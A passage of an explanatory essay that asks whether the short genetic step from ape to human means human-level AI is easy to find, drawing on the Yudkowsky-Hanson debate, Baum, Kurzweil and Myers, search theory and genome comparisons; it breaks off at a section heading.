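# Short designs and long searches: whether the small genetic step from ape to human means that human-level AI is easy to find

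## What is the argument, and what is the objection to it?

Human-level AI is a computer system that can do roughly the whole range of mental work that people do. One argument about how hard it is to find comes from biology. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived millions of years ago, and their DNA is still so similar that the differences would fit in a small computer file, yet only humans do physics. Some writers infer that getting from an ape's mind to a human's requires only a small change in design, and that engineers whose machines come close to the ape's level will soon pass the human level. Critics answer that a short design can still be very hard to find, and that natural selection took millions of years to find this one.

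The argument starts from a count of the information in the genome, the complete DNA of an organism. The unit is the bit. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 10 bits can pick out one item from 1,024, and n bits can pick out one item from 2^n. DNA is a long double chain whose links, the base pairs, come in four varieties at each position (biologists write them A, C, G and T), and it takes two yes-or-no questions to settle which of the four stands at a given place. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. At 2 bits each that makes 6 billion bits, and since a byte is 8 bits, 750 million bytes, or 750 megabytes. This is a ceiling, because DNA contains a great deal of repetition, and repetition costs little to write down. (A person carries two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds very little.)

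The count puts a limit on description length, the number of bits needed to write a design down in an agreed language. Here the language is DNA, and the living cell interprets it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on machine intelligence who was then at the Singularity Institute, made the inference in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* the ingredients lie scattered over an hour or so of talk. Put in order, they come to this:

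1. The human genome holds at most 750 megabytes, and at least nine tenths of that is junk by Yudkowsky's estimate, so the design of the brain is a small thing, simpler than Windows Vista.
2. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our DNA (95 per cent, by the figure he used), so whatever separates their brains from ours takes up a small part of an already small file.
3. The two lineages parted only about 5 million years ago, too recently for natural selection to have built complex new machinery, and brain scans show almost the same areas in both, some of them larger in humans. The algorithmic step from ape to human was therefore small.
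4. An AI project whose system nears the ape level needs only a comparably small step, and will soon be past the human level.

Yudkowsky calls human intelligence "the last layer of icing on the cake", but he argues that this small addition had an enormous effect. Chimpanzees do not outperform people in any branch of science. He does not think upbringing explains the difference, because the ape Kanzi grew up among researchers and picked up human skills by watching them teach his mother, yet did not go on to develop science. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reasoning from one sample.

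A critic can accept the first three steps and reject the last. Description length is a property of the finished design. Search effort is the number of candidates a searcher must try to find a good one, multiplied by the effort of trying each. You can't work out the search effort from the description length alone. A 20-digit passcode fits on a slip of paper, but a machine trying a billion codes a second would need about 1,600 years, on average, to find it. If the lock clicked at every correct digit, the machine would need at most 200 tries, even though the passcode would be just as long. Getting from "the step was small" to "the step will come soon" therefore requires a premise about the search.

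Yudkowsky did have such a premise. He guessed that researchers were missing about ten more insights of the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality, and he said this was an intuition that he couldn't support with a body of experiments. He also thought people misjudge the problem because it confuses them. In his view, we know why it is hard to build a star, but nobody will know how hard it is to build a mind until we are no longer confused about it. That is fair, but a confusing problem may also turn out to be a hard one. Counting megabytes doesn't help here because, as a reader remarked in the comments under the *Partial Transcript*, one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than a petabyte (a billion megabytes) of parts lists containing ten.

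Eric Baum, a physicist who moved into machine learning, connects short designs and long searches most explicitly. Baum (2004), in *What is Thought?*, describes the genome as compact source code and the brain as the executable program it produces. He thinks the program works because the source code is compact. A short program that copes with a great many different situations cannot have memorised them all, so it must have captured some real structure in the world, which lets it cope with new situations too. Baum (2008), in *Project to Build Programs that Understand*, discusses how hard such a program is to find. Evolution went through some 10^44 creatures to find one, and he calls it hopeless to compete with that by simulating evolution on a computer.

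Baum thought it equally hopeless to write the program by hand. Finding the most compact program that fits the data is, in the cases theorists have studied, typically NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the problem grows. On this account, the brevity of the design is part of the difficulty, because very compact code takes a lot of computation to find and may be hard to understand once found. Baum still expected people to get "a huge jump on evolution", because they can say what a useful part of a mind is for even when they cannot write it, and so can break the problem up and run an automated search on each piece.

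Baum's view of the difference between apes and humans does not clearly support either side. He attributes the difference in thinking largely to nurture, meaning the concepts people have accumulated over thousands of years and passed on through language. If he is right, the genetic difference is small partly because most of the difference in thinking is not genetic. Kanzi's case suggests that upbringing cannot explain all of it. The genetic and cultural explanations are compatible if a modest genetic change allowed humans to learn and pass on what others had worked out, but then the change was valuable because of what it let people accumulate afterwards.

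Other writers have mainly disputed what evolution implies for engineers. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano was unconvinced by the ape comparison because natural selection favours fitness in the present environment, not intelligence. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, revisits the scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superhuman in a very short time. According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects the serious danger to come from a future "brain-like" kind of AI, not from language models.

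All of them assume that we can learn something about the size of the brain's design from the genome. A public quarrel in August 2010 was about whether we can. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, had estimated how much code it would take to simulate a brain. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, quotes the calculation from a news report: 3 billion base pairs make 6 billion bits, or about 800 million bytes in Kurzweil's rounding; compression reduces that to 50 million bytes; half of those concern the brain; and those 25 million bytes correspond to a million lines of code.

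PZ Myers, a developmental biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, called the premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains a set of molecular tools and rules for when to use them, not a wiring plan. The brain takes shape as billions of cells grow, signal to one another and respond to their surroundings. His example was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids encoded in about 140 bytes of DNA. RHEB helps regulate cell growth with several other proteins, but nobody could have worked that out from those bytes. Biologists had to alter one protein at a time and measure the effect on the others.

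Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from its DNA. He had used the genome only to show that the brain's design could not need trillions of lines of code, and he pointed to the repetition in brain tissue, where one module of the cerebellum recurs about ten billion times. Myers (2010) replied in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* that if a seed of information starts a process and later interactions add more, the size of the seed does not limit the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil's reasoning to counting the transistors in an Intel chip to show how little information it takes to make all the software that runs on it.

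Myers is right about development, and the doubt he raises has two parts that need separate answers. One is whether growth itself can add design. A commenter under *Mechanisms too simple for humans to design*, an essay on how compact living things are, argues that it cannot, using the example of the game Minecraft, which builds a whole intricate landscape from a short random seed. If you want a particular useful arrangement at a particular spot, and that arrangement takes 100 bits to specify, you will have to try something like 2^100 seeds. Similarly, random DNA gives proteins that fold in complicated ways but do nothing useful. The brain has a specific inborn connection that reduces heat production when the body is short of food. Since nothing in chemistry favours that connection over thousands of harmful ones, some stretch of DNA must specify it. With about 25,000 genes for the entire body,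 the genome cannot specify very many such details.

The other part concerns the cell and the womb, without which DNA does nothing. The usual reply is that these are themselves largely products of the genome. The mother's DNA specified the egg's machinery and the womb, so counting them separately would mostly count the same information twice. This reply is good but incomplete. Another reader of the essay supposes that lizard DNA in a human egg would not produce a lizard, and a third notes that description length always depends on the language. A solver for linear equations is a small project in plain Basic but a single line in Octave, which was made for such work. This hardly matters when comparing humans with chimpanzees, because their cells read DNA in nearly the same way and most of the cell's contribution cancels out. It matters more to an engineer, who has a computer and no cell. Nobody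 knows how many bytes it would add to translate the DNA into computer code. One participant in the discussion would be surprised by more than 10 megabytes, while another expects a simulation of the organism in ordinary code to be very large.

Unlike an Intel chip, a child's brain more or less acquires its own software by growing up among people. Myers has a point that an adult brain contains far more information than a genome could hold, and he mentions that every neuron of the cortex's main type differs from its neighbours in ways that no gene specifies. Kurzweil had said much the same earlier, in Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, where he put the data in the brain's connections at a million times the information in the genome. Neither remark weakens the inference if we separate the learning algorithm, the procedure by which a brain or a program acquires skills and knowledge from experience,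 from what it has learned. The code that trains a modern AI system is likewise tiny compared with the trained system, which can run to terabytes. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* sets out a strong version of this view, in which the genome supplies the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits, and experience supplies every significant mental skill. Other researchers think that evolution built in many more special-purpose parts. On either view, the 750 megabytes limit only what is inborn, which is the part an engineer would have to find.

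So the genome's size can serve as an upper limit on the length of a description of the brain's inborn design, though translating that design into computer code could add an unknown amount. But the genome's size gave Kurzweil no basis for predicting a date, and Myers had the stronger argument on this point. The instructions for making the protein RHEB take up only 140 bytes, yet it took years of laboratory work to learn what the protein does. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) took a position somewhere between the two men on prediction. It added that deeper study of the brain keeps revealing more layers of complexity, so progress measured against today's understanding of the problem will look greater than it is.

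Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, found a similar gap in a related argument. Some people conclude that AI will cross the range of human ability very quickly, because the brains of the slowest and the cleverest humans are almost identical. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, replies with the analogy of a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same, though some barely move because they have a broken fuel tank. Repairing one of those is quick, since it already contains nearly all of the design work for a fast car. A home-made car that has just reached two miles an hour lacks that design, even if it is as fast as the broken ones. Grace adds that harmful mutations would keep up a spread of ability among humans whether or not better brains were hard to design, so the spread is poor evidence of how hard designing them is.

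Grace herself, in a reply to a reader, attributes the gap between the best chimpanzee and the best human to real improvements in design rather than to defects in the chimpanzee. The part of her argument that still applies is about what the builder already has. The DNA that separates humans from chimpanzees measures a conditional description length, which is the number of bits needed to write down a design for someone who already has certain knowledge or parts. In this case, natural selection already had a complete ape to work on. An AI that matches an ape on some tests may do so by quite different means, in which case the small addition that made the difference in our ancestors might not help it.

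Few people in this dispute deny that some fairly simple change, or a handful of them, set human minds apart. A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* agrees, and says the real issue is whether we should expect researchers to miss such changes. That depends on two questions that arguments about megabytes of genetic information conflate. The first is whether the search was hard for evolution, which started from a working ape and selected only for survival and reproduction. The second is whether it is as hard for people, who have no ape to start from but can form an idea of what they are looking for.

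## Is a thing that can be described briefly easy to find?

Many cases lie between a passcode lock that stays silent and one that clicks at every correct digit, and a smaller lock makes them easy to compare. Suppose it has a row of 40 switches, each either up or down, and exactly one setting opens it. Writing down that setting takes 40 bits, whatever the lock's mechanism, but the length of the search depends on how the lock responds to wrong settings.

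If a wrong setting just leaves the lock shut, the searcher has all-or-nothing feedback. There are 2^40 settings, about 1.1 trillion, and on average the searcher will try half of them, 2^39 or about 550 billion, before finding the right one. Trying them in a clever order doesn't help, because each failure rules out only one setting and gives no hint about the others.

Suppose the lock has a dial that shows how many switches are right. The searcher then gets graded feedback, meaning it can see partial progress. It sets the switches arbitrarily, reads the dial and flips the first switch. If the number goes down, it flips the switch back. It does the same for the other switches, so the lock opens within 41 tries, counting the initial setting and up to 40 flips. This is hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping the ones that help. The search doesn't have to be systematic. If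 half the switches start out wrong, a searcher that flips a random switch each time, remembers nothing and keeps only improvements needs about 145 flips on average.

Most real problems lie between these two locks. Suppose the switches form eight blocks of five and the dial counts only blocks that are entirely right, so that four correct switches out of five score no better than none. A searcher who knows where the blocks begin and end must try up to 31 new settings for each block. Including the first try, that makes 249 tries at worst and about 125 on average. For blocks of k switches, the worst case is 1 + (40/k) × (2^k − 1).

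| Switches that must be right together | Most tries needed | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 249 | 0.25 seconds |
| 10 | 4,093 | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | 35 minutes |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,776 | 35 years |

The description length is 40 bits in every row. So a length of L bits caps the search at about 2^L candidates, provided the searcher can recognise success, and the feedback decides how far below the cap the search falls. What matters most is the largest group of choices that must all be right before any of them shows a benefit. (In biology the counterpart is a set of mutations that help only together.)

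Graded feedback can also mislead. In *The SuperScott and Morgan Freeman FAQ*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a television cartoon in which he has to colour a chessboard with two colours so that no neighbouring squares match. He tries design, going through every colouring, and an evolutionary local search, which is less efficient than design. Only two of the 2^64 colourings (about 18 billion billion) are right, so local search could be much faster than enumeration. But suppose the left half of the board has settled into one of the right patterns and the right half into the other. The only clashes are then along the seam, and changing any single square increases their number. A search that changes one square at a time and accepts only improvements will stay stuck there, although someone who could see the whole board would fix it by swapping the colours on one half.

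Cryptographic keys can be short and still be out of reach. A 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, is only 16 bytes long. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about 5 billion billion years on average to find the right one, some 400 million times the age of the universe, and no published attack is very much faster than trying the keys. AES was designed so that a key with 127 correct bits gives the same gibberish as one with 64, so a searcher gets no sign of being close. Nobody designed the space of possible brains to hide the good ones, which is some reason to think that finding a brain is not like finding a key. But it doesn't follow that every useful part of a brain can be reached through a series of small improvements.

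The lock also differs from most design problems in having only one answer. If 1,024 settings opened it, a searcher with no dial would need about a billion tries instead of 550 billion. Proteins show how much this can matter. They are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so there are about 10^104 possible chains of 80, and it takes 346 bits to specify one of them. But in an experiment that the mathematician Warren Smith discusses in *Information content of human intelligence and life* (2006), Keefe and Szostak found that about one random chain in 10^11 could bind to ATP, the molecule in which cells carry energy. So 37 bits are enough to specify a chain that binds to ATP, and about 10^11 tries are enough to find one without any feedback. Anyone who estimates the length of a search from the length of the particular design that evolution found will overestimate it, perhaps enormously,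 if a great many other designs would have worked as well.

### Searching through programs

A design for a mind is more like a program than a row of switches. Programs are harder to search through because they can be any length and some run forever, with no general way to tell in advance which ones. In 1973 Leonid Levin, a Soviet computer scientist, published a search procedure that handles both problems.

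The procedure in Ray Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI* starts with a small budget of computing time, T, and runs each program for a share of T equal to the program's probability, p. In the simplest version, a program of L bits has probability 2^−L, the chance of producing it with L coin tosses, so each extra bit halves its share. If no program produces an answer that passes the test, the procedure doubles T and starts again. A program that never halts uses up only its own share. If a successful program takes time t to run and test, Solomonoff calculates that the whole search takes at most 2t/p, which is 2^(L+1) times t for a program of L bits.

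So the search will take at most about 35 minutes to find a 20-bit program that runs in a millisecond. A program of about 400 bits is still only about 50 bytes, less than a line of ordinary text, but the multiplier is then 2^400, or roughly 10^120, which *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) calls "quite impossible in the observed universe".

The guarantee is still remarkable. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that the multiplier depends on the length of the best program for a kind of task, not on the size of the particular problem. One general procedure is therefore as good as the best specialist up to a constant factor, even on tasks nobody has foreseen. But that factor can be astronomically large. Marcus Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, reduced it to 5 by searching for proofs that a program is correct and fast.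 His method adds a fixed running time that is exponential in the length of a proof, however, and he admits that this "somewhat spoils" the practical use.

Levin's procedure is a short program that will solve any solvable problem whose answers it can check, but it takes too long to be useful for anything large. Smith similarly wrote down a mathematical definition of intelligence and proved that a very short program satisfied it. He did not count this as an engineering success, because the program would run for a very long time before doing anything interesting. If brevity were the only requirement, the search for AI would have ended decades ago. The brain's design is both short and quick to run, and that combination is hard to find.

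### What knowledge takes off the search

A searcher using Levin's procedure who has reason to think some candidates more promising can give them larger probabilities than their length alone would justify, and the bound 2t/p still holds with the new p. Before he met Levin, Solomonoff had been using the ratio t/p as a rough estimate of search time, where t is the time needed to test the solution and p is the probability the solver assigns to it based on present knowledge. He named this ratio "conceptual jump size". It depends on both the problem and the solver, so the same problem can be a small jump for one solver and an impossible one for another.

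In Solomonoff's example, a test takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10^−16, which corresponds to a description of about 53 bits. The jump size is 10^10 seconds, more than 300 years. If the solver has learned from earlier problems which pieces of code tend to recur, and can therefore describe the solution in half as many bits, the probability rises to 10^−8 and the search takes 100 seconds. If the description were a third of its original length, the search would take about a fifth of a second.

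He expected that a good text compressor could shorten program code by a factor of two or three. One had shortened a file of Lisp code by a factor of more than six, but much of that came from compressing the long names that programmers give to functions, and shorter names do not help anyone find a function that works. A saving that shortens the search has to come from knowledge of what the parts of a solution do.

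The length of the shortened description is conditional on what the solver already has. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015), the conceptual jump size grows exponentially with the information in a new concept relative to the concepts already known. Suppose that a design consists of three components in a certain order, and each takes 200 bits to write from scratch. The design is then 600 bits long, and there are about 10^180 strings of that length. A searcher who already has a library of 1,000 components that includes these three needs about 10 bits to pick each one, or 30 bits in all. That leaves a billion candidates, which take at most 12 days to test at 1,000 a second. If the searcher also has good reason to consider only 50 of the components, 125,000 candidates remain, and testing them takes about two minutes. If the benefit of each component can be measured separately, 3,000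 tests are enough even without the shortlist.

The length of the search still depends on how long each test takes. If each test is an experiment that lasts a day, a laboratory running one at a time would need 2.7 million years to test a billion candidates, and more than three centuries to test the shortlist of 125,000.

Baum sought this kind of saving. He thought the search would become manageable if people could divide a program into half a dozen tasks and build each from a handful of meaningful modules. With 1,000 modules to choose from and three used per task, six tasks that can be tested separately require about 6 billion trials. If only the finished program could be tested, the number would be 10^54. So his scheme needs both a good library of modules and a way to tell that one task is done before the others are.

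For jumps that are too large, Solomonoff proposed a training sequence, a series of problems that each require only a small addition to what the solver learned from the earlier ones. Splitting one 60-bit jump into three of 20 bits cuts the number of candidates from about 10^18 to about 3 million. But whoever writes the sequence has to know roughly where it leads. Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* reports Alex Solomonoff's answer to how a machine could learn things that no teacher knows. The machine would run short searches on every available piece of data, count a program as a success if it got enough of the data right, and build its own training sequence from the successes. He thought this would be very slow. He also suggested giving a program more computing time whenever it prints another correct bit, which adds graded feedback to Levin's procedure.

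Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest speed-up that experience can give a search equals the information that past data share with the solution. Ten shared bits can make a search about 1,000 times faster, and 40 can make it about a trillion times faster. They also prove that this logarithm can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks, so a solver gains little from experience in a very simple world, where there is little to learn. Their theorems apply to problems where a checker can verify any proposed answer, but they say that most real problems also require the solver to learn what counts as a good answer.

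The comparison between apes and people needs two qualifications. First, the 30 bits don't include the work of finding the 1,000 components, so a step with a small conditional description length can come at the end of a very long search. Second, a searcher's beliefs can be wrong. Levin's procedure gives each candidate time in proportion to its probability, a policy that Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* calls "bias-optimal", but it is optimal only relative to those probabilities. If experts are confident that the answer lies among 50 components and it needs a 51st, they will search longer than someone with no opinions, or for ever if they have ruled out the 51st.

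### Baum's arithmetic

*Book Review* (Palermo, 2020) quotes at length a passage from *What is Thought?* in which Baum compares the length of a design with the number of trials that evolution had. One way to find the shortest program that reproduces some body of data is to try all programs in order of length. Before reaching the programs of n bits, the searcher must try those of n − 1 bits, of which there are 2^(n−1). Baum estimated very roughly that evolution had gone through 10^35 creatures on the way to human beings. He concluded that this many trials might allow an exhaustive search of strings about 100 bits long, but not much longer.

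The conclusion is right, but the passage as Palermo prints it gives 10^33 programs for 100 bits, whereas 2^100 is about 10^30. Baum's 10^35 trials would cover all the strings of about 116 bits, and a more accurate count of creatures would change this little. Smith's later count came to between 10^42 and 10^44 organisms without viruses, up to a billion times Baum's figure, and a factor of a billion adds only 30 bits. Smith also calculated an upper limit for the planet. If every atom on Earth had taken part in testing a new configuration every nanosecond for a billion years, the tests would have covered strings of 250 bits. With all the atoms and all the time in the observable universe, he gets 360 bits.

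He was thinking of the origin of life. The ceiling is a real constraint there because natural selection could not favor partial progress before anything reproduced. The smallest genome he lists for a free-living bacterium has over a million bits, thousands of times more than the ceiling allows. He infers that the first living thing must have been far simpler than any organism known today.

Baum estimates that the program in human DNA is about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, which is much less than the 750 megabytes of the raw genome but still too long for an exhaustive search to find. He then supposes an algorithm that finds the best n-bit program after trying only n^4 possibilities. For 80 million bits, that is 4 × 10^31 possibilities, which he rounds to 10^32, and evolution may have tried that many.

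Palermo finds this intriguing as an intuition pump but points out weaknesses in the analogy. There may be no such thing as the fittest organism (he asks whether humans or ants are fitter), and making a creature that reproduces its genes is not obviously like printing out a fixed body of data. Baum also did not derive the fourth power from anything known about mutation or selection, but offered it as an example that fits within 10^35 trials. With 80 million bits, any power up to about 4.4 would fit as well. The estimate of 80 million bits is also shaky. Smith reworked another of Baum's calculations, which counts proteins by function rather than exact sequence, corrected an arithmetic mistake, and got 1.7 million bits for a whole human being. He warned that this relies on a dramatic extrapolation from the single experiment on ATP. If his figure is right, powers up to about 5.6 would fit.

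The search need not have followed a power law at all. If the lock from earlier had 80 million switches and each showed its own benefit, about 80 million tries would be enough. If the switches came in blocks of 96, and a block showed no benefit until all 96 were right, the searcher would need about 7 × 10^34 tries, which is still within Baum's 10^35. Evolution's problem could have been anywhere between these extremes. The arithmetic proves that evolution must have had feedback on parts of designs rather than searching blindly through whole ones. But it barely limits how many parts had to be right together before any benefit appeared, which is what an engineer would want to know.

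A simple mathematical model gives Baum's guess some support. *Mathematical Simplicity May Drive Evolution's Speed* (Quanta Magazine, 2018) reports that Gregory Chaitin, a founder of the theory of description length, published a book in 2012 that treats evolution as a random walk through the space of possible programs. His organisms are programs that each compute a whole number, and programs that compute larger numbers are fitter. The goal is the largest number that any program of N bits can compute. Exhaustive search takes time exponential in N. Someone who picks the right mutations by hand and applies them in the right order needs time proportional to N. Random mutations whose improvements accumulate take between N^2 and N^3, provided that each mutation is itself a small random program that rewrites the organism. So cumulative blind search can be much closer in speed to deliberate design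 than to exhaustive search. But the model relies on an oracle that can tell which programs will ever halt, which neither a computer nor nature could supply.

Baum thought evolution had done better than ordinary hill climbing because it learned how to search. His example, in the passages Palermo quotes, is a gene called *ey*, which in effect means "build an eye here". Once evolution had found switches like that, it could try combinations of whole organs and body parts instead of combinations of random letters, most of which do nothing. In the terms used above, it had built a library, which reduced the conditional description length of the next improvement.

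### Does NP-hardness settle the matter?

Baum's case against writing a mind by hand rests on NP-hardness. Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n^2 or n^4. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" quickly, even if finding the proof might take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. A famous example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. No one has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists, though no one has proved it.

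Baum extrapolates to the mind from the cases that learning theorists have studied. One can object that the theorists had to define learning narrowly to prove anything, and that the extrapolation is itself unproven. But even if the extrapolation is right, his conclusion doesn't follow from it.

If the experts are right, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but a particular instance may still be easy. For example, programs have found tours through tens of thousands of cities and proved that they are the shortest possible. Neural networks are a more relevant example because most current AI is built on them. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of three units can fit a given set of examples is as hard as any problem in NP. Yet engineers routinely train networks with billions of adjustable numbers by a form of hill climbing. They can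 do this because their data are not the worst case and because they can use a larger network than the smallest one that would fit the data.

Using a larger network points to the argument's other weakness, which is that a good program need not be the shortest. Finding the shortest program is, in general, worse than NP-hard, because no method can always do it, however long it runs. Solomonoff did not see this as much of an obstacle. He compared it with the travelling salesman problem, where you can tell which of two tours is shorter without knowing how far either is from the best, and where a good tour is still useful. Baum wanted a compact program because it would cope with new situations, and there is no sign that a program a tenth longer than the minimum would fail to.

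Baum's two claims are also in tension. If evolution found its program after a number of trials that grows like n^4, it was using a fast method in the technical sense, and the experts believe that no fast method solves an NP-hard problem. Both claims can be true only if evolution was not solving the NP-hard problem and settled for a program that was compact enough. Palermo makes the natural suggestion that some kind of hill climbing could find a good program in about that many trials once you stop asking for the best, but engineers may settle for less than the best too.

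None of this shows that the search is easy. Breaking a cipher is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, so some problems are hard in the typical case as well as the worst case. Whether finding a mind is one of them depends on the structure of that problem, which we can't learn from the label NP-hard.

### The advantage of short targets

Yudkowsky's side is at least right that a shorter target is easier to find when the problems are otherwise alike. Removing one bit halves the longest possible search for the lock's combination, and also halves the time Levin's procedure needs to find a program. If you know nothing else about two designs, you should expect the one with the shorter description to be found first.

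Nature may also favour short descriptions more directly. Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued in 2018 that in many systems, random inputs produce simple outputs far more often than complex ones. The probability of an output is at most about 2^(−aK − b), where K is an estimate of its description length and a and b are constants that depend on the system. They tested this on the folding of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA), on systems of differential equations and on a model of financial trading. Coin tosses illustrate the reason. The chance that 1,000 tosses will spell out 01 repeated 500 times is 2^−1000. But if the tosses spell out a program, and some 30-bit program prints that pattern, the chance of getting the pattern is at least 2^−30, because later tosses make no difference.

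Johnston and colleagues applied the idea to evolution in 2022. They found the same bias in protein complexes, in RNA structures and in a model of the gene network that controls cell division. Symmetrical shapes, which take fewer instructions, come up much more often among random mutants than irregular ones. They argue that this helps explain why symmetry is so common in living things, since natural selection can only act on variants that have arisen.

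This *simplicity bias* does help a blind searcher, but the probability of an outcome still falls exponentially with the length of its shortest recipe. In the example, that recipe is 30 bits long, while the finished object is 1,000 bits. If the shortest recipe runs to millions of bits, a single random draw still has almost no chance of producing the object. The formula also gives only an upper bound on the probability, so a simple outcome can be rare too. And simple outcomes need not be useful, since most of the very short programs that coin flips could produce do nothing of value.

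The bias is therefore more likely to matter for single steps than for a whole design. Baum mentions that one mutation can give a fly a second pair of wings in place of its halteres, the small knobs it uses for balance. Writing the instructions for a wing from scratch would take many correct letters of DNA. But a fly's genome already contains those instructions, so a second pair needs only a short change in where the fly uses them, and random mutation often produces short changes.

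## How much did natural selection have to find between ape and human?

The number of letters by which two genomes differ is a poor guide to how much natural selection had to find. One mutation can give a fly a second pair of wings, while millions of other changes to an animal's DNA have no detectable effect. The raw difference is all the DNA that differs between humans and chimpanzees. The selected difference is the part that spread because it helped its carriers survive and reproduce. Natural selection found only that part, and the rest accumulated by chance, as it does in any two populations that stop interbreeding.

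### How many bytes separate the two genomes?

The consortium that published the chimpanzee genome in 2005 counted about 35 million single-base differences from ours and about 5 million insertions and deletions, which are stretches of DNA that one species has and the other lacks. Across the roughly 2.4 billion base pairs it could align, 1.23 per cent of the bases differed. *MUMmer4*, a paper about a program for comparing genomes, compared later versions of both sequences and found a difference of 1.93 per cent across 2.78 billion base pairs. The later versions were more complete, and the older count may have missed more small insertions and deletions.

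Complete genomes raised the estimated difference again. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, read the DNA of six ape species almost from end to end, including repetitive regions that earlier projects had skipped. Between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape's genome did not line up one-to-one with another's, and these differences affected 5 to 15 times as many bases as single-letter changes did. Published figures for the similarity of humans and chimpanzees therefore range from nearly 99 per cent to below 90, depending on how one counts long stretches that are missing, repeated or moved. Part of this range is technical, because alignment programs handle repeats poorly. A single copying accident can also duplicate or delete a million bases, so the affected bases far outnumber the mutations.

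The new letters alone, at 2 bits for each of the 35 million changes, take about 9 megabytes. But the letters are useless without their positions, which can be recorded compactly as the distance from each change to the next. The changes are 86 bases apart on average, and a distance of that size takes about 8 bits. The new letter takes another 1.6 bits, since there are only three alternatives to the old one. That makes about 9.4 bits per change, or 41 megabytes altogether.

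About half of these changes happened on the human branch, the line of descent from the common ancestor to us. A file that turned the ancestor's genome into ours would need about 17.5 million entries and take up 23 megabytes. This is slightly more than half of 41 megabytes because the changes lie farther apart, and longer distances take more bits to record. The rearranged DNA would add to this. Yoo and colleagues found about 327 million bases of it per ape lineage, which would take up 82 megabytes uncompressed but much less after compression, because so much of it is repetitive.

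Many of the single-letter differences are also older than the split between the two species. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the common ancestor had an effective population size of 198,000. Effective population size is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that loses genetic variety at the same rate as the real one, and it is usually well below the actual number of individuals. By the standard formula, two copies of a stretch of DNA in such a population trace back to a single original about 396,000 generations earlier, or some 10 million years at 25 years a generation. The split happened only about 6 million years ago. So probably more than half of the single-letter differences already existed as variation among the ancestral apes, and the two branches ended up with different versions.

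### How much of the difference did selection favour?

Less than 15 per cent of the human genome shows detectable signs of selection, according to a figure cited in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022). Most of those signs come from selection that prevents change by weeding out harmful mutations. Changes that selection favoured are rarer and harder to recognise.

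Genetic changes are easiest to count in proteins. A typical protein differs between humans and chimpanzees in two amino acids, one changed on each branch. With roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, that makes about 20,000 changes on the human branch. Adam Boyko and colleagues estimated in 2008 that natural selection had favoured 10 to 20 per cent of the amino-acid differences between the two species, and that the rest were neutral or nearly so. By that estimate, the human branch has 2,000 to 4,000 selected changes in the proteins of the whole body.

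Most functional DNA controls when and where genes are active rather than coding for proteins. Geneticists look for selected changes there by finding stretches that hardly changed in other animals for a very long time and then changed quickly in our ancestors. Katherine Pollard and colleagues, who began this work in 2006, called these stretches human accelerated regions. The most extreme, HAR1, is 118 bases long and is active in the developing cortex. Chimpanzees differ from chickens at two of those bases and from humans at 18. Later searches brought the number of known regions to about 3,000. John Capra and colleagues predicted in 2013 that at least 30 per cent of the regions they studied act as switches for genes during development, including brain development.

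A region of the genome can change quickly without selection, either because it has lost its function or because a bias in how cells repair DNA favours certain letters. If a search uses only one human genome, a variant that only some people carry can also look like a difference between species. To avoid that error, *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes refine the identification of rapidly evolved regions in humans* aligns eight human copies of the genome with twelve from other apes.

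If each of the 3,000 regions contains five selected changes, then adding the 4,000 in proteins gives 19,000 changes. Listing them takes about 20 bits each, mostly to give the position, for a total of just under 50 kilobytes. That is about one five-hundredth of the 23 megabytes. The true figure could be lower, since selection did not favour every change in an accelerated region. It could also be much higher, because this count leaves out duplicated genes and the many variants that selection favoured only weakly.

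Nobody knows what share of this concerns the brain. Selection also acted on upright walking, diet, skin and, above all, disease. In the ape genomes of Yoo and colleagues, the signs of selection around a cluster of immune genes are among the strongest 0.1 per cent. But the same study lists human-specific genes that biologists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex, such as *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*. Both arose as partial copies of older genes. A duplication takes only about 80 bits to describe, however long the copied stretch, because the description needs only the stretch's start, its length and where the copy goes.

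### How fast can selection store information?

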